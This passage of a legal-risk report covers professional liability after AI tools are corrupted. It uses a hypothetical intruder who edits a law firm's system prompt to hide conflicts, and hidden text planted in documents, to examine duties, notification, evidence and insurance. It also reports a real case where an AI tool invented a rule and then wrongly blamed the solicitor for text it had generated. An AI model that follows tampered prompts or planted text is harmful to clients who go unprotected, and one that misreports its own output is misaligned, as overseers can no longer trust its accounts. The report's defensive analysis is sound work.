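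According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), Oregon's bar holds that lawyers have a duty to supervise the company that provides the agent, rather than to treat the agent as an assistant. A firm can at least ask that company who can edit the system prompt. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, extends the duty to the company's own suppliers.

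A firm can be responsible for its work without having broken a professional rule. In Formal Opinion 483, *Lawyers’ Obligations After an Electronic Data Breach or Cyberattack* (2018), the American Bar Association accepts that intruders sometimes defeat reasonable precautions, but says a lawyer risks an ethical violation when a lack of reasonable effort causes the breach. Bush and Gray think that failing to screen incoming documents or verify important output may violate the duties of competence and supervision. This is uncertain because no reported US decision appears to have disciplined a lawyer for relying on a tool that an attacker had corrupted.

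### The letters from Pinsent Masons

The closest English ruling concerns a lawyer who relied on an AI tool's answer without checking it, and involves no attacker. In May 2026, Judge Mullen examined two letters that the law firm Pinsent Masons had sent to the High Court in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*. A junior solicitor had asked the firm's AI tool what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. The tool's output described a power that did not exist and cited a real insolvency rule as its source. The output also included repeated advice to check the wording against the official text, but apparently the solicitor never did. A senior associate and a partner approved the first letter without checking the rule or knowing that AI had been used to help write it.

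When the court asked where the quotation came from, the firm sent a second letter, also drafted with the tool, which described the false text as a summary of several provisions. The judge found both letters misleading but accepted that the two supervisors, who remained accountable for the junior solicitor's work, had not meant to mislead anyone. He said that if the firm had given the true reason and apologised, he might have done no more than ensure that it paid its clients' costs.

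In *AI in practice*, written for the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, Menzies (2026) applies the case to accountants and concludes that errors aren't necessarily fatal, but how a professional handles them is critical.

The ruling offers only partial guidance on attacks, because the court did not have to decide how much checking a lawyer owes when nothing in the document looks wrong. Anyone who looked up the insolvency rule would have found the error within minutes, but the report on Belmont contained no false statement for Arden's partner to look up.

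### New rules in California and Connecticut

The governor of California signed S.B. 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Medeiros and Ross, lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors in anything they use. They must also tell the court when they have used generative AI for a document they submit, and personally verify every citation in a filing.

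A lawyer could check every sentence of the assistant's report in this way and still miss Corran. The act does preserve the general duty of competence, so Arden could argue that a careful lawyer would have read the share register. The act's AI provisions do not cover what a lawyer should do after an attack.

On 23 June 2026, Connecticut's judges issued rules requiring anyone who files a document to independently verify the citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced. Steele (2026), in *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, reports that a violation could end the case. The state's Appellate and Supreme Courts have since also published AI rules, according to Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*.

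Ward explains that the June rules were written to address invented material, without prompt injection in mind. Judge Spader therefore relied on older duties of good faith and candour as well when he sanctioned Elliott. He also warned lawyers about putting material from the other side into their own AI tools. Ward cites courts that have criticised lawyers for failing to notice an opponent's invented citations. A court might similarly criticise a lawyer who missed an opponent's hidden text, although hidden text, unlike an invented citation, is not visible on the page.

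### Accountants, doctors and financial advisers

The international code of ethics for accountants, issued by the standard-setter IESBA, requires accountants to determine whether a technology's output is appropriate for the purpose before they use it. The ICAS code, which is based on it, also calls for safeguards. The UK Financial Reporting Council's auditing standards make the partner in charge responsible for the audit's quality and name automation bias as a threat to professional judgment.

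For auditors, the equivalent of the missed conflict would be a forbidden financial interest in the company they audit. If an audit firm discovers such a breach, the IESBA code requires it to end the interest, assess whether its objectivity has suffered, and report the breach to those who oversee the company's management. If no action can resolve the breach satisfactorily, the firm must take steps to end the audit. These duties apply even if the firm broke the rule by accident, so they should cover a breach caused by an attack on its AI tool.

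Doctors in the UK must be open with patients when treatment goes wrong. The General Medical Council expects them to put things right if they can, apologise, and explain what happened and its likely effects. A doctor who prescribed the tripled opioid dose in Doctronic's altered summary would owe the patient that explanation, no matter who planted the figure.

US investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty under federal law. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires an adviser that finds it has caused foreseeable harm to retail customers to act in good faith to put things right, with compensation where appropriate. If a planted note had steered an adviser's recommendations towards one fund, the adviser would have to do more than apologise and delete the note.

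### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to ensure they are robust and secure throughout their lives. Where appropriate, suppliers must guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Organisations that use such a system must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

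The category covers AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps courts apply the law, as well as many AI-based medical devices. A law firm's own conflict checker would probably fall outside it, so Arden could not count on Article 15.

The Act originally applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A firm should check the dates in the current version of the Act before it relies on a supplier's promise of compliance.

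### Six weeks of missing warnings

Suppose the intruder's edit to the firm's system prompt, which limited the conflict check to majority owners, went unnoticed for six weeks. A firm that opens 2,000 matters a year would have opened about 230 in that time, including Arden's.

The firm should save the altered prompt, the access logs, the model's version number, the documents the assistant read and the reports it wrote as evidence. It should also ask the supplier in writing to stop deleting records. If the supplier keeps logs for only 30 days and the attack began 42 days ago, the logs for the first 12 days of the attack are already gone.

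The court used 59 pages of saved chat to reconstruct how Pinsent Masons had produced its letters. The chat also shows why a firm should not ask a suspect tool to explain its output. When the solicitor asked where a false quotation had come from, the tool attributed it to the solicitor's message, although the tool had generated the text ten days earlier.

A log of prompt changes would show exactly when the tool was compromised. Without one, the firm could compare old backups or look for the last report that flagged a minority owner, which suggests that the original rule was still in force when it was written.

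Reports with no such flag are weaker evidence, because those matters may not have involved a minority owner who is also a client. If one matter in 20 does, 40 matters in a row would include none about 13 per cent of the time. The firm opens nearly 40 matters a week, so it could easily misdate the edit by a week. It should choose the earlier date, since checking another week's matters at 20 minutes each would take only about 13 hours.

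Identifying the affected matters is harder when a compromised assistant has left out warnings than when data has leaked. After a leak, a firm can often use access logs to list the files the intruder opened, but a missing warning leaves no such record. The firm has to go through every report from the period, including those that look complete, and work out what each should have contained.

Staff can check for conflicts of interest by comparing ownership records with the client list. Searching for the owners' names in all 230 matters would take about 77 hours. They should use both the current client list and the one from the time, since some clients may have left. Rerunning the restored assistant would be quicker but less reliable. If 12 of the matters contained a conflict and the assistant caught 90 per cent of conflicts, it would probably miss at least one.

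Other corrupted judgments leave nothing specific that a firm can search for. If the intruder had made the assistant favour early settlement, experienced lawyers would have to reread each recommendation and decide whether an uncompromised tool would have advised something else. The lawyers might disagree with each other, and some clients would already have settled.

Once the search turns up Corran, a partner has to decide whether the firm can keep acting for Arden. A lawyer with no connection to Corran should then review the advice Arden has already received, especially on price and on the promises that Belmont's owners should give. If the firm cannot continue, another firm will have to do this review. If Arden has already completed the purchase, correcting the advice will not by itself reverse it.

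### What to tell Arden, and what to tell Corran

Opinion 483 fits this attack awkwardly. Its definition of a breach includes an event that significantly impairs a lawyer's ability to do the work, which could cover an assistant that hides conflicts. But it requires lawyers to notify clients only if the event involved, or probably involved, the clients' confidential information. If the intruder changed the prompt and read no client files, the opinion may not require notice.

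Formal Opinion 481, a companion opinion on lawyers' mistakes, fits better. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers must inform current clients when they make material errors*, a lawyer must promptly tell a current client about an error that is reasonably likely to harm the client, or that would reasonably make the client consider leaving. A missed conflict could easily meet the second test even if the advice was sound. Whether the lawyer may correct the error before telling the client depends on the facts.

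Neither opinion requires lawyers to tell former clients. If Arden had bought Belmont and closed its file before the firm found the edit, the opinions would not require the firm to tell Arden, though other law or the firm's contract might. The opinions are only guidance, and each state's own rules control.

The firm also has to protect Corran's confidences. It may have to reveal that Corran is a client with a tax dispute to explain the conflict to Arden. It may also have to reveal Arden's planned purchase to ask for Corran's consent. It needs each client's permission before telling the other enough to decide. Under the Model Rules' commentary on conflicts, if Corran refuses to allow the necessary disclosure, the firm can't properly ask Arden to consent. It would probably have to withdraw, and might be able to give Arden only a limited explanation.

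The firm should tell Arden as much as confidentiality allows about what changed, when, and which work it affected. It should also say what it has not been able to establish. After a data breach, Opinion 483 requires firms to disclose this and to update clients on important developments. It is less clear what the firm owes clients whose matters passed the second check. They suffered no apparent harm, but some might consider leaving if they learned that the conflict check had not worked for six weeks.

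### Regulators and notification laws

All 50 US states have breach notification laws, which typically apply when someone obtains personal information. EU data protection law also covers unauthorised alteration of personal data, and it generally gives organisations 72 hours to tell the regulator. An edited system prompt contains no personal data in itself, but the firm still has to investigate because an intruder who could rewrite the prompt may also have been able to read client files.

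Professional regulators can take an interest in an incident even if no data was lost. Pinsent Masons referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, and Judge Mullen treated this as appropriate. Martin advises firms to work out in advance who decides whether an incident has occurred and which deadlines then apply under the law and their client contracts.

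### Who bears the loss

Arden's claim would normally be against the law firm, because Arden hired it. To win damages for negligence, Arden would have to show that the firm was careless and that Arden lost money as a result. The second could be difficult to show if Arden would have bought Belmont at the same price with other lawyers.

Arden might instead dispute its law firm's fees. In 2018 California's Supreme Court held that an undisclosed conflict made another firm's agreement with its client unenforceable, though it left open whether that firm could still be paid something for its work. The firm in that case knew that it also represented the opposing party in unrelated matters. Arden's lawyers did not know about their conflict, so a court might treat them more leniently.

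The firm could then try to recover its loss from the supplier. Its case would be stronger if the intruder had broken into the supplier's database than if a partner had chosen a weak password. But software contracts commonly disclaim the accuracy of AI output and limit damages to about a year's fees. If the firm paid $60,000 a year and owed Arden $2 million, it would still bear 97 per cent of the loss under such a limit. Courts can refuse to enforce some limits, and in the UK those in a supplier's standard terms generally have to be reasonable. A large firm can negotiate a higher limit for security failures, but a small one may have to accept the standard terms.

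The model's developer would have a good defence here, since the model followed the altered prompt. That defence would be weaker if the developer had carelessly trained the model on poisoned data. *AI Risks Professional Service Firms Must Address Now*, an article by the accounting firm Pease Bell, argues that professional firms bear the full responsibility and that no case has held an AI company liable for false information. The article is undated and provides no survey of cases to support this. It also mentions AI companies' argument that US law protects them as it protects websites that carry other people's posts. It is disputed whether that protection covers text that a model generates.

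A new EU directive that treats software as a product will make some claims easier for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer whose product is defective can't reduce its liability to an injured person merely because a hacker also contributed to the harm. This could help a patient injured by a corrupted medical tool, but not Arden, because the directive doesn't cover companies' claims or purely financial losses.

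The attacker most deserves to bear the loss but is often the hardest to sue. Bush and Gray list fraud, unfair competition and unlawful computer access as possible claims. These claims would be useful if the firm traced the hidden line in the share register to Belmont's advisers. An unknown intruder who edited the prompt may never be found, or may have no money.

No reported decision appears to have divided a loss like this among a professional firm, its supplier and the model's developer. Courts would start from existing negligence and contract law, but nobody can yet say how they would judge a firm that had tested its tool and followed official guidance.

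### Whether insurance would pay

Professional indemnity insurance covers claims that a firm's work harmed a client, while cyber insurance typically pays for investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. Both insurers could refuse to cover an attack that changes the firm's advice. The indemnity insurer might cite an exclusion for cyberattacks, and the cyber insurer might argue that the intruder stole and damaged nothing. The firm should read the two policies together. Martin also suggests asking whether a cyber policy covers activity that the firm's own systems started.

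Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability, that would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Read literally, it could apply to Arden's claim even though a human intruder caused the problem. Courts have not yet settled how to interpret such wording. English solicitors have more protection because their regulator sets minimum insurance terms, which allow a cyber exclusion to remove cover for some of the firm's own losses but not for its clients' claims.

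Indemnity policies usually cover claims that clients make during the policy period, whenever the mistake occurred, and often let a firm report a problem before anyone has claimed. The firm should tell its insurer about the edit as soon as it finds it, because a policy it buys later may exclude problems it already knew about. Policies also commonly forbid a firm to admit liability without the insurer's consent. The firm can still give Arden the facts it is free to share, and should not wait for the insurer's reply to do so.
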